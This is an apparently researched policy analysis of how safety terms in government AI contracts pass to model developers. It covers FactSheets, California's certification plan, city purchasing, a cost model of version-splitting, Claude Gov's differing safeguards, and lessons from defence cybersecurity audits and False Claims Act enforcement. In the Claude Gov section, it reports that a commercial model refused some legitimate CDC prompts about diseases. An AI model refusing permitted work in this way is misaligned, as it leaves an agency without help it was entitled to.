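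Vendors explained fairly well what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 sheets got the top score on that. They described their training data poorly, and 22 sheets got the lowest score on it, often because the vendor wrote something like "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one sheets contained no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a metric without giving a number. None of the vendors that reported results had tested on a publicly available data set, so an agency could hardly compare two products.

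The interviews suggest several reasons. Vendors treated the form partly as advertising, since potential customers might see it in the public registry. They also worried that competitors would read anything they sent to a government, because public records laws could force its release. The coalition mostly reviewed sheets for completeness and did little to verify the answers.

Another reason is that many of these vendors build on a model such as GPT-4 and said they had no access to information about its training data. Some of them proposed standard answers for the common models. This would be sensible, because a developer could answer once and every vendor that uses its model could copy the answer. Without something like that, vendors face questions they can't answer, and the FactSheet has little effect on the developer, which could answer them.

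The study is limited as evidence about large developers because the nine vendors the researchers interviewed had at most 200 employees. The sample of 39 sheets is also small, since the researchers say hundreds of vendors use the form. Still, the low scores come from vendors that chose to submit a sheet, and those that refused would presumably have done no better.

### California's certification plan

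California could ask for more than a city can because it buys much more. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26 on March 30, 2026. The order gave two state departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts, according to Mondaq's *California Publishes Executive Order On AI*. A company might have to attest to and explain its safeguards against illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, its efforts to reduce harmful bias, and its protection of civil rights and liberties, including free speech and freedom from unlawful surveillance.

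An attestation is weak proof. A developer that already publishes a policy on each subject could sign almost immediately. The state would learn more if it also asked for test results, which the departments could still recommend.

The order also calls for reforms to keep the state from contracting with companies that courts have found unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. This would probably exclude few developers, since it depends on a court judgment. Another provision lets state agencies keep buying from a company that the federal government has designated a supply chain risk, if California's chief information security officer finds the designation improper. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* connects this provision to the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic, after the company refused to support certain surveillance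 and weapons uses.

So far the order has produced mostly plans rather than rules. It lacks the force of law and doesn't direct agencies to re-examine existing contracts, according to Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026). The departments' 120 days to deliver recommendations ended on July 28, and it is unclear whether they did so. Newsom signed another AI order, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), on September 18. It refers to the March order but mentions no finished certification and adds no purchasing rule. It deals mainly with possible changes to the laws that bind all large developers. Until a certification exists, agencies still have the purchasing guidelines that the administration wrote after a September 2023 order.

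California has also had trouble identifying the high-risk AI systems it uses. LAist's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that state officials found six in use in 2026, a year after reporting none. An agency is unlikely to put special terms in the contract for a system it doesn't recognise as high-risk.

### How cities actually acquire AI

Everything described so far assumes a purchase with a solicitation, competing offers and a negotiated contract. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) found that cities often get AI in other ways. The researchers interviewed 19 employees, mostly from technology and innovation departments, in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024.

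The most common gap is the cost threshold. City employees can make low-cost purchases with a government purchasing card, without going through the procurement department. They can buy a chatbot subscription this way as easily as stationery, though it can carry more risk. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5, and in another, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its vendor. When a city acquires AI like this, it accepts the vendor's standard terms, and nobody sends a FactSheet or adds a clause.

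Cities also accept donated software, and they "piggyback" on contracts that another government has already signed, often without negotiating new terms. Vendors sometimes add AI features to software already under contract. Several city employees struggled to turn these features off when the software was part of a system the city needed.

Piggybacking could help buyers who care about safety, because if the first government gets good AI terms into its contract, every later buyer inherits them without extra effort. The coalition's members had shared more than 100 cooperative purchasing contracts by August 2025, so buyers already have a way to pass such terms on, but that count doesn't show whether the contracts contain strong ones.

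Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most AI outside the formal process. Their interviews make this plausible, but the researchers didn't count purchases, so they can't establish what share is acquired this way. They recruited through personal contacts, and the sample leans towards large cities. Smaller cities probably have less oversight, since their employees more often felt unprepared. The interviews took place while the coalition was releasing its first templates, and some cities will have changed their practices since.

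### Weak bargaining power

Cities had trouble getting what they asked for even in formal purchases. Vendors refused to say whether they would train models on city data, or to report accuracy separately for different demographic groups, often calling the information proprietary. Some vendors were helpful, but the researchers heard many more stories about unhelpful ones. One city kept a drone system out of settings where it was inaccurate because the company had been open about the system's limits.

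What a city did next depended a lot on who had authority inside it. One technology director, working under a policy that required an AI review, refused a purchase when the vendor told her that basic performance data was proprietary. In other cities, AI reviewers could only advise, and purchases went ahead even when vendors had not met the city's standards. A city council can give reviewers binding authority without any cooperation from vendors, which makes this perhaps the easiest reform available.

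Even when vendors answered, buyers couldn't always judge the answer. One privacy specialist described asking vendors for a statistical measure of accuracy and then not knowing whether the number was good. The coalition's FactSheet doesn't solve this, because it asks for metrics but leaves each agency to decide what level is acceptable.

These findings are evidence against the idea that public buyers as a group can change the AI market. A vendor that turns down one mid-sized city loses very little. California is different, and according to the Bloomberg Government commentary, vendors can't afford to leave its market. That is plausible for a company whose main customers are governments, but less obviously so for a developer with hundreds of millions of private users.

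### One model for all of these buyers

A developer that sells the same model everywhere can meet many of these demands with the same work. The responses in the table are plausible guesses at the cheapest way to comply.

| Demand | Buyer | Cheapest plausible response |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to 23 questions | GovAI Coalition members | One set of answers for every agency and vendor |
| Attestation about illegal content, bias and civil rights | California, if it adopts the certification | A signed statement based on existing policies |
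| Signed test reports and design choices | European buyers that use the high-risk template | One confidential file, updated with each major version |
| A required level of accuracy for a particular task | European buyers that fill in the annex | Tests by the company that built the tool, with the model unchanged |
| Notice 30 days before a material change | GSA | A later release for everyone, or an older version for government customers |

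Documents are easy to combine, so the developer writes for the most demanding buyer and gives the others a shorter version. A strict European or Californian rule would probably have its widest effect on documentation.

Updates are harder. Suppose a developer wants to replace its model for all customers on March 1, 2027. The GSA clause requires the contractor to notify the government by January 30. A European supplier might have to repeat its compliance check and update its documentation before it can switch. The developer can delay the release for everyone until these steps are done, so private customers also get the new model later and perhaps better tested. Or, if a separate version is cheap enough to maintain, it can keep the old model running for governments and release the new one to its other customers on schedule, without the rules affecting them.

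Buyers' demands can also conflict. European buyers want suppliers to look for and reduce bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination. A developer that adjusts its model for them may have to disclose the change in the US, because the GSA clause covers changes made for foreign governments. The Energy Department would then want the adjusted model tested for ideological and viewpoint bias as well as demographic bias. A single model could pass all of these tests, but a change made for one buyer might lower its score on another buyer's test.

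Small buyers probably gain more from using the same wording as everyone else than from using strict wording. A developer can ignore one city's questionnaire, but the same 23 questions from several hundred agencies would be harder to ignore, and would take less work to answer than different questions from each agency. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to adapt only the parts of the coalition's templates they liked best, which loses some of that advantage.

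## How a contract term reaches the company that trains the model

A developer facing a new contract term can refuse the sale, comply only in a version for the government, or change the product for everyone. Only the last option produces a spillover, meaning that a requirement on public purchases changes what private customers get.

### A simple model of the choice

Four amounts determine which choice pays best. All of them cover the same period, say a year:

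- *V* is the value of the public sales after the ordinary costs of serving them, including the credibility that a government customer gives the developer with private buyers.
- *C* is the cost of doing what the term requires.
- *S* is the extra cost of maintaining two versions.
- *L* is the private profit that the developer loses if it makes the change for everyone. It is negative if private customers like the change.

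A developer that refuses the sale gains nothing and pays nothing, so its payoff is zero. The other two payoffs are:

*government version = V − C − S*

*change for everyone = V − C − L*

Both lines contain *V* and *C*, so the choice between them depends only on *S* and *L*. The developer makes a separate version if that costs less than the private profit it would otherwise lose (*S* < *L*), and changes the product for everyone if *L* < *S*. It refuses if the cheaper way of complying still costs more than the sale is worth, that is, if *V* < *C* + min(*S*, *L*), where "min" is the smaller of the two.

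In this model, the size of the government's order affects whether the developer complies, but not how far the change spreads. Doubling the order might persuade a developer that had refused to comply, while private customers keep the old product. The common argument that governments can shape a young market through their purchases therefore also requires that two versions cost the developer more than one version acceptable to all customers.

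In the model, the rule has no effect if private customers like a change so much that it earns back more than *C* without any public sales. A developer that knew this would have made the change anyway.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an agency requires a stricter filter on questions about hacking. The figures here are invented. Selling to the government is worth $50 million a year to the developer, with $30 million in profit on the contracts and $20 million from private buyers who trust the developer more because the government is a customer. The filter costs $10 million. If the developer applies it to everyone, it loses another $25 million because some programmers find the filter annoying and leave.

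| Cost of two versions ($ million) | Refuse | Government version | Change for everyone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 35 | 15 | Government version |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 15 | Government version |
| 30 | 0 | 10 | 15 | Change for everyone |
| 60 | 0 | −20 | 15 | Change for everyone |

Changing the model for everyone would lose the developer $25 million in private sales, so it becomes the better option once two versions cost more than that. But without the $20 million gained from credibility, the developer might refuse both options. If two versions cost $30 million, for example, the government version would lose $10 million and the change for everyone would lose $5 million.

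The cost of keeping two versions can also fall over time, because much of it is probably for setup, such as separate hosting, security approvals and staff. If the developer in the third row later built a government version for another reason, and adding the new filter to it cost only $5 million, the developer would give private customers the old filter back. Each government version therefore makes the next spillover less likely.

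### Which practices are cheap to split

The model gives different answers for the different kinds of safety practice. The results in the table are predictions from rough costs, not measurements.

| Safety practice | Cost of two versions | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Very low | Everyone gets it, unless it contains secrets |
| Testing | Low if both versions use the same model | One set of tests, but perhaps only the government sees the results |
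| Filters and standing instructions | Low | Government version |
| Training | Moderate to very high | Change for everyone, or refusal |
| Security of customers' data | Low | Government version |
| Security of the model itself | High if both versions use the same weights | Change for everyone |
| Incident reporting | Low | Only the government gets the notice |

Changing the initial training for one customer is the most expensive option because the results of training are in the model's weights, so the developer has to train a second model from the start. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on narrower material, costs much less, but the developer has to repeat the work and the safety tests whenever it releases a new base model. A filter is separate from the weights, so the developer can switch it on or off for each customer.

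Developers can easily split documents or share them, so a small consideration can decide which they do. A developer worried about competitors, as the GovAI Coalition's vendors were, would give the government the detailed file in confidence and publish a shorter one.

A developer can secure an agency's data by keeping it on separate servers, without changing security for its other customers. But if the agency and other customers use the same model weights, a thief can steal whichever copy is easier to reach, so protecting only the government's copy achieves little.

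GSA's drafts show how a rule can apply to the parts of an AI system that developers can change without retraining the model. According to Mondaq, the March draft's ban on refusals targeted system prompts, filters and restrictions on use, and did not require retraining. The June draft kept the ban but expressly ruled out requiring a contractor to retrain the model or alter its weights, according to Letson and colleagues. A developer could have complied with either draft by changing only a government version, leaving the safeguards for other customers as they were. An agency using that version might still have encountered refusals that came from the model's training.

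The final GSA clause requires contractors to logically segregate government data from other customers' data, MeriTalk reports. It also gives them only limited rights to distribute custom enhancements dedicated exclusively to government use, according to Legal 500. If an agency pays for a better safety filter on those terms, the developer may not be allowed to offer it to private customers. The developer could probably still use the general lessons, because the clause lets contractors keep the rights to "general capability gains" that do not derive from or reveal government data.

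### What differs in Claude Gov

Anthropic makes a separate set of models, Claude Gov, for national security customers, and the Defense Department has used them since March 2025. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government, describes three layers of protection on the commercial model and how Claude Gov differs. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) gives the company's own account.

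| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Trained to follow human values and intentions more reliably | Less prone to refuse work such as handling classified documents or analysing threats |
| Live safeguards | Detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and sometimes intervene | Record a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
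| Usage policy | Forbids, for example, exploiting cyber vulnerabilities and surveillance without consent | Permits foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare |

This fits the model fairly well. Anthropic would presumably lose a great deal if it let every private customer use Claude for offensive hacking, so *L* is very large and a separate version makes sense. More surprisingly, the split extends to Claude's own behaviour. The complaint mentions a custom fine-tuned version for classified networks, so the cost of splitting at least this kind of training was acceptable for a customer as large as the Defense Department, though it probably wouldn't be for a town.

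Claude Gov also limits what Anthropic can learn. A developer can study attempted misuse of its commercial models and improve its safeguards for everyone. Anthropic cannot see Claude Gov's risk scores, so it would not learn from a government user's misuse unless the government told it. The company says that it tests these models rigorously for safety and that it built them using feedback from agencies about classified information, important languages and cybersecurity data. Better language skills could easily reach the commercial models, but that would improve their capability rather than their safety.

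Not every agency uses the government edition. In 2025 the CDC was using the commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work, according to the District Court. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, but a safeguard designed for the general public can easily block those questions.

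For the wider government market, Anthropic emphasises security rather than changes in how its models behave. *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of government* describes Claude models approved at FedRAMP High, the programme's strictest level for sensitive but unclassified data. Agencies can use them through Amazon's and Google's cloud services or through Palantir, a data-analysis company, and keep control of their data. These are differences in hosting and data handling, and the model predicts that a developer will confine such differences to a government edition.

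All of this evidence comes from one developer, Anthropic, and much of it from a lawsuit in which the company wanted to show how well it had served the government, although the court treated the differences in safeguards and usage policy as undisputed. The editions show that developers can and do split products for governments, but they can't show how often a developer found splitting too expensive and changed its main model instead, because such a change would look like any other update.

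### When another company signs the contract

The developer often never sees the contract, because the prime contractor is a reseller or an integrator, a company that builds the model into a larger system. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told the General Services Administration (GSA) that most contractors in this market integrate or use someone else's model. These contractors generally can't, for example, guarantee that the model is neutral or stop the provider's staff from reviewing content.

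When an agency's prime contractor uses another company's model, a contract term must pass through at least two agreements to reach the developer. The agency puts the term in the prime contract. If the contractor's own agreement with the developer doesn't contain a matching duty, the contractor asks for one. The developer can accept, offer its standard terms or ignore the request. Mondaq gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company gets its model through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another, under a click-through agreement that it can't negotiate.

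Suppose the 200-person company earns $2 million a year from the department and pays the developer $100,000 for the model. The contract may be vital to the company, but the developer's profit from the company is less than $100,000, which a few weeks of lawyers' time could use up. If 300 such companies asked for the same terms, $30 million in sales would be at stake, and the developer might find it worthwhile to write one government addendum for all of them.

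Flow-down is supposed to pass contract terms on to the developer, but GSA's test depends on who handles government data, so it might not cover the developer. If a cloud company hosts the model and the developer never touches the data, the duty may stop at the cloud company, which can protect the data but can't change how the developer trained the model. The Defense Department, for instance, uses Claude Gov through partners' platforms, and Anthropic can't directly see how the department uses it. It is unclear whether GSA would treat a developer in that position as handling government data.

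Developers of open-weight models are even harder to reach through a contract. A contractor that downloads such a model accepts an "as-is" licence, in which the developer typically disclaims responsibility for how others use it. There is no agreement to which anyone could add a duty. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, made this objection to the June draft. It added that contractors can't audit the training decisions behind someone else's model. Contractors can still test what the model does and add their own filter, so a safety term could still improve the product that the agency receives, but it wouldn't change the developer's practice.

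A contractor that can't get the developer's agreement can still look for existing proof. Legal 500 reports that contractors may use subcontractors' attestations and materials such as FedRAMP approvals and audits to show that they chose their suppliers carefully. Will notes that the final clause calls for "best efforts" in vetting those suppliers. Relying on existing proof is probably the most common way for a GSA term to reach a large developer, but it is a weak one, because the developer can send everyone the same certificate without changing its practices.

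The contractor can also charge the government more for the risk, or not bid at all. The Association for Competitive Technology expected both if companies couldn't find out how the government would test their models. The integrator has its own *V* and *C*, and it can refuse a sale that the developer would have accepted.

An integrator can also switch to another developer. Switching would be the strongest pressure if integrators did it over safety, but the known cases concern access to the government. After the Defense Department blacklisted Anthropic, a partner replaced Claude with a rival model in a project for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic's chief commercial officer said that this eliminated more than $100 million in expected revenue, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Bloomberg Government's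 *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reported that Figma, a design software company that sells federal agencies features built on Claude, told investors a lasting ban on Anthropic might harm its sales to the government. These companies respond quickly when using a model puts their right to sell at risk, but they have much less reason to switch over a term that they can satisfy with an attestation.

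### How much governments are worth to a developer

Public sales seem to be a small part of a leading developer's revenue. In a March 2026 court filing, Anthropic's head of public sector said the company expected more than half a billion dollars in annual recurring revenue (income from subscriptions and continuing contracts) from public customers that year, according to The Standard. Half a billion dollars would be 5% of a total revenue of $10 billion, or 1% of $50 billion. Anthropic is growing too fast for any exact percentage to stay correct for long, but a share in the low single digits, or even below 1%, seems likely. The company was trying to show the court how much it stood to lose, so it had no reason to choose a low figure.

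It is unclear how much OpenAI, Google and xAI earn from governments. For Google, the share of revenue is almost certainly tiny, because its parent company makes most of its money from advertising.

A developer is less likely to extend a change required by governments to its private customers when governments provide only a small share of its revenue. Suppose that share is 2% and all sales are equally profitable. If extending the change drove away slightly more than 2% of private business, the developer would lose more than it earns from all its government customers combined. A developer considering only current revenue would therefore make the change for everyone only if private customers liked it or barely noticed it.

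Current revenue understates how much government customers are worth to developers. Anthropic's annualised public-sector revenue quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and the company projected that this business would grow to multiple billions within five years. A developer that believes such a projection will accept terms that this year's sales alone would not justify.

Credibility with private buyers is harder to measure. Anthropic's filings contain some of the few available figures. After the blacklisting, negotiations with financial institutions worth about $180 million together ran into trouble, one customer paused a $15 million contract, and another halved a $10 million one. More than 100 business customers asked the company what was happening. Anthropic expected to lose more than $150 million a year in recurring revenue directly from defence contracts, so the private deals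 at risk were of a similar size. But these figures reflect the effect of a public accusation that the company was a security risk, including buyers' fear of being caught up in it. A developer that quietly declined to bid for a contract would lose far less.

### What the near-free offers imply

In August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each offered federal agencies access to their models for a dollar or less per agency. The offers came through OneGov, a GSA programme for negotiating government-wide deals. The developers can't have been selling for the fee at that price. They probably wanted later paid contracts, agency staff who were used to their products, and a prominent customer.

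A $1 price weakens the ordinary remedies in a contract. If the vendor breaks a safety term, the agency can withhold only $1. GSA's cap on decommissioning costs, which is 25% of the order's value, would be 25 cents if that value were the price. The agency also can't easily argue that it has paid for extra testing.

The government can have bargaining power even when it pays almost nothing for a model. Several developers were willing to supply their models almost free, so before agencies adopted any of them, GSA could have turned one developer away and still had others. Whatever the current fee, the threat to end a deal matters because the developer could lose future business. GSA ended Anthropic's OneGov contract in 2026, according to the court complaint reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*.

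The government probably has the most bargaining power when it signs its first contract with a developer. Once an agency's daily work depends on one model, the developer can use that dependence as leverage when the introductory price ends and the parties negotiate a full price. If an agency wants safety terms, it should ask for them while the model costs a dollar, even though the developer earns least from the deal then.

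### When the developer's terms shape the government's

Terms can also pass from the developer to the government. Anthropic's usage policy for defence work reached the Defense Department through the companies whose platforms the department used, because those companies had to accept the policy. The policy was more permissive than Anthropic's commercial one, so the customer had influenced the developer, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department used Claude under those two limits until it demanded their removal.

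The limits were purely contractual, and the District Court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The company might never have known if an official had broken them. A developer can make a limit harder to ignore by training the model to refuse requests that break it, but then it has to judge in advance which requests are legitimate, and the CDC's experience shows how that can go wrong.

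Most agencies have much less influence over a developer's terms than the Defense Department does. GSA's clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, but it is part of the contract between the government and the company that signed it. An integrator may therefore have to allow an agency to do something that its own agreement with the developer forbids. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked GSA to protect contractors when a provider refuses to change its standard terms, since the contractor would otherwise be liable for a decision it didn't make.

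## Whether anyone checks: lessons from cybersecurity clauses

When a contract term reaches the developer, the buyer still has to find out whether the developer follows it. The buyer can accept the supplier's signed statement, read the supplier's documents, run its own tests on the product or rely on an outside auditor.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
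| Self-attestation | A supplier that admits a gap or refuses to sign | Mistakes and lies | The supplier's time |
| Document review | Missing plans, contradictions between documents | Safeguards that exist only on paper | Officials who understand the documents |
| Testing by the buyer | Bad behaviour in the situations it tests | Rare failures, and whatever happens inside the company | Designing tests and interpreting the results |
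| Third-party certification | Gaps between the documents and actual practice | Changes after the visit, and anything the standard leaves out | Auditors' fees, preparation and waiting |

US terms for language models mostly use the first three methods. The White House memo relies on documents, the Energy Department has contractors run their own bias tests, and GSA can test models itself.

For US defence cybersecurity, *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites official cost estimates of about $14,300 a year for a company that assesses its own security and $37,000 for one that needs outside certification. For 80,000 companies, the difference comes to about $1.8 billion a year. Neither per-company estimate includes the cost of installing the security measures.

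### What defence contractors promised

Defence cybersecurity probably provides the best US evidence on checking suppliers' compliance, because the Defense Department has imposed one standard on very many suppliers and tried several ways to verify it. The standard, SP 800-171 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), protects "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, such as technical drawings of military equipment. Since October 2016 the department's rules have required all its contracts and grants to include a clause imposing the standard.

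The standard contains 110 security requirements, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's report *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023). They range from controlling who can log in to tracking incidents. A contractor must meet each requirement or have a plan to meet it, and a bidder attests that it complies or will comply. A company with large gaps could therefore attest honestly if it had a plan to close them.

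### What the auditors found

In 2018 the defence secretary asked the DoD Office of Inspector General to check whether contractors were protecting controlled information on their own networks. For its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), the office selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors that had contracts worth at least $1 million. It dropped 17 because their contracts had expired or didn't involve controlled information, or because the information was kept on government systems. It assessed the remaining nine, plus one from an earlier audit.

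All nine had weaknesses. Of the ten, seven did not enforce multifactor authentication, such as a password combined with a physical token, and seven did not enforce strong passwords. Six were slow to fix vulnerabilities, and six did not protect information on removable drives. An administrator at one company that had signed contracts containing the clause said multifactor authentication was a financial hardship for small businesses. Another company that had signed such contracts thought it unnecessary because its building was secure.

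The sample was small and not random, so it can't give a failure rate for all contractors. But the nine companies held 3,374 defence contracts between them, so they were not minor suppliers.

Contracting offices had no process for verifying a company's security before or after award, and they did not always know which contractors held controlled information, so they could not enforce the clause even if they wanted to.

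One contractor set up its network for multifactor authentication only during an audit, although the clause had been in its contract all along. In this case, the audit seems to have prompted a change that the clause alone had not.

Later audits found similar problems. Between 2018 and 2023 the watchdog published five reports covering 29 contractors. One of the reports was on the protection of the department's AI data and technology. The five reports contained 116 recommendations on cybersecurity weaknesses. In October 2023, 24 recommendations on contracting officials' oversight were still open, some after four years.

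Schoemaker cites two larger sources, both from 2022. In a survey of 300 defence suppliers, 70% claimed compliance on the basis of a self-assessment, but only 13% met the minimum requirements. The Defense Department reported hundreds of unmet requirements across audits of 117 suppliers. If each audit covered all 110 requirements, there were 12,870 checks in total, so "hundreds" of failures could be only a few per cent. This is strong evidence that many suppliers fell short of what they had signed, but much weaker evidence of how far short they fell.

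### The move to outside audits, and the retreat

After the 2019 audit, the department introduced three levels of confidence in a supplier. Confidence is low after a self-assessment, medium after a government review of the security plan with an interview, and high after a visit to verify that the plan is working. The new assessment rule did not apply to existing contracts, and the DoD Office of Inspector General warned in 2022 that problems under those contracts could stay undetected.

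In 2020, the department also introduced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The original version would have required most suppliers to get an outside audit before they could win a contract. Frank Kendall, who later became Air Force secretary, objected that private auditors would decide who could bid, which he considered the government's job. After receiving about 850 public comments, the department cut the number of suppliers that would need an outside audit from 221,286 to 78,085.

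CMMC now has three levels, based on how sensitive a contractor's information is, and a separate four-phase timetable. Phase 1, which began on November 10, 2025, requires self-assessments. Phase 2 would have required outside certification for many Level 2 contracts from November 10, 2026, but the department suspended it on July 13. Suppliers had complained of costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars and long waits for auditors, according to CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*.

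On September 3 the department made the suspension binding through a class deviation, the same kind of instrument GSA used to introduce its AI clause. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that the deviation orders contracting officers to remove third-party assessments from solicitations and existing contracts. Contractors must still meet the NIST standard. National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* explains that the department will enforce it through self-assessments and "select" government-led assessments.

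By late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The pause was still in place on November 18, when small contractors testified to Congress. So ten years after the clause became standard, the department again relies mainly on contractors' reports about themselves.

The case for the retreat rests largely on cost. The department cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside audit and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. If the two groups are similar, a company that no longer needs the audit would still bear about two-thirds of the cost. Requiring protection for less information may be a better way to save money. In MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data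 Marking*, contractors complained that unclear markings lead companies to secure entire packages of data when only a small part is sensitive.

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, gave another reason, saying that "compliance doesn't equal security" because an assessment describes a company at one point in time. That is true, but a self-assessment has the same limitation, and no independent assessor has checked it.

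Many suppliers kept working towards certification after the department paused Phase 2. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a summer 2026 survey in which 78% of respondents were still working towards certification or already had it at Level 2. Only 23% of prime contractors said they were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors. The company behind the survey, Redspin, sells CMMC assessments, so its sample may favour firms committed to certification. Suppliers may also be continuing because they expect the requirement to return.

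Civilian agencies went through a shorter version of this cycle with software. In 2022 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to collect a form from software makers attesting that they followed secure development practices. A senior executive's signature was normally enough. In January 2026 the office withdrew the government-wide requirement, calling the process unproven and burdensome, and let each agency decide whether to keep using the form.

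### What a broken promise can cost

A government buyer that discovers a breach can withhold payment, which is quick but works only while it still owes the contractor money. It can also terminate the contract, but if a court or appeals board later finds the termination unjustified, the government may owe the contractor for work done and the cost of winding down.

The government can also debar a company, excluding it from new federal contracts, generally for up to three years. The company can contest this, and officials must consider whether it is trustworthy now, so a firm that has replaced the managers responsible for the misconduct and fixed its systems may avoid debarment.

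The False Claims Act threatens a larger bill. To win a typical case, the government must show that it is more likely than not that:

1. the company submitted a claim for payment, or caused someone else to submit one
2. the claim was false, or misleading because of what it left out
3. the company knew this, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth
4. the falsehood was material, meaning that it could naturally influence the decision to pay.

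Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. This matters for safety terms because an employee often knows whether the company ran a test, even when the buyer can't tell.

The last step, materiality, can depend on how the agency behaves. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that labelling a requirement a condition of payment does not settle whether it is material. If the government knows of a breach and pays in full anyway, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. The Energy Department's AI clause has such a label, but officials would weaken the case that the clause is material if they ignored known failures.

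A company that loses owes three times the government's damages plus a penalty for each false claim, which was up to $27,018 in 2023. A contractor that sent 20 false invoices and caused $1 million in damages would owe $3 million plus up to $540,360. On a $1 deal for a language model, triple damages based on the price would be only $3, so the penalty for a single false invoice would be much larger than the damages.

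### A $13 million settlement

On November 3, 2026, the Justice Department announced that the aerospace contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace would pay $13 million to settle allegations about their cybersecurity. The case covered work for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA (Legal 500, *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors*, 2026).

The government alleged that the companies claimed payment between January 2018 and October 2024 while knowing they did not meet the security requirements in their contracts. For long stretches they allegedly had no proper system security plan, the document that describes a company's systems and how it protects them. It also alleged that they had not fully implemented the required controls or carried out plans to correct problems, and that they had submitted inaccurate assessments. From February 2023 they allegedly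 stored engineering documents with a cloud provider without making sure it met federal security standards.

The government did not allege that anyone had broken into the companies' systems. This may be the most useful feature of the case for AI, since a developer could in principle be liable for a false statement about its safeguards before they fail. But the case was settled, so it doesn't show how a court would have ruled on each allegation.

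The settlement also came almost nine years after the first disputed claims, and a developer might replace its model many times over that period.

A large penalty deters little if a company expects nobody to check. A contractor that put the chance of a $13 million settlement at 1% would have an expected loss of $130,000. At the November hearing, the head of a five-person company said he had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for and pass an outside assessment. A company that small would face a much smaller claim, so its expected loss would be lower still. More frequent checks might therefore deter violations more effectively than higher penalties.

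### Why AI is harder to check

An assessor can check whether a computer locks after three wrong passwords. There is no comparable list of agreed checks for truthfulness, neutrality or adequate guardrails, so two honest testers could ask a model different questions and reach opposite conclusions.

Buyers can more easily enforce terms about what a developer does than terms about what its model is like. If a developer says it ran its safety tests before every update this year, records showing an update without a test would prove that false, but a claim that its model is objective is hard to disprove. The Energy Department's duties to test for bias and check compliance every year are the kind a buyer can enforce, whereas GSA's duty to make "reasonable efforts" towards objectivity mostly isn't. However, a developer can meet a testing requirement by running a weak test.

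False-claims liability could also reach a developer that never signed a government contract. An integrator that repeats a developer's false test results in good faith probably lacks the knowledge required for liability. But the developer might be liable for causing the false claim if it knew the results were wrong and that the integrator would use them to get paid by the government. This would be difficult to prove, but liability of this kind would avoid some of the problems with flow-down.

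### Can buyers regulate by contract?

Sanchez-Graells (2023), a procurement law scholar who focuses on the UK, doubts that they can. In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that "regulation by contract" wrongly presumes that the public buyer is the stronger party and writes the rules. In practice, the buyer has to control both the technology company and the public body that uses the system. The buyer borrows standards from industry, while the company has more power to set the contract's benchmarks and controls the self-assessments. He proposes an independent authority instead.

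Schoemaker doesn't address Sanchez-Graells but is more optimistic. He argues that procurement rules can give force to otherwise voluntary AI standards, as they did in cybersecurity. He would reserve audits for riskier systems and use outside auditors, but leave the final decision to the government. He would also train purchasing staff before the rules take effect. He notes that the Defense Department did not formally require training in handling controlled information until 2020, years after contractors first had to protect it.

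The defence record supports Sanchez-Graells on self-assessment. Many contractors did not meet a detailed standard they had agreed to, even though a government body had written it. His remedy addresses the right weakness, since an independent authority could check suppliers without each agency developing its own experts. But the record also supports a narrower version of Schoemaker's argument, that contract duties can work when someone checks compliance. He wrote in 2024, before the department suspended the outside audits. The suspension suggests that political support for checks can disappear once suppliers start paying for them.

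AI buyers have a large advantage over the Pentagon because they have far fewer companies to check. Most agencies use models from a few developers, and one good evaluation of a model could serve all the agencies. If ten developers each needed an annual $5 million evaluation (an invented figure), the total would be $50 million a year, a small fraction of the extra $1.8 billion that Schoemaker cites for defence certification.

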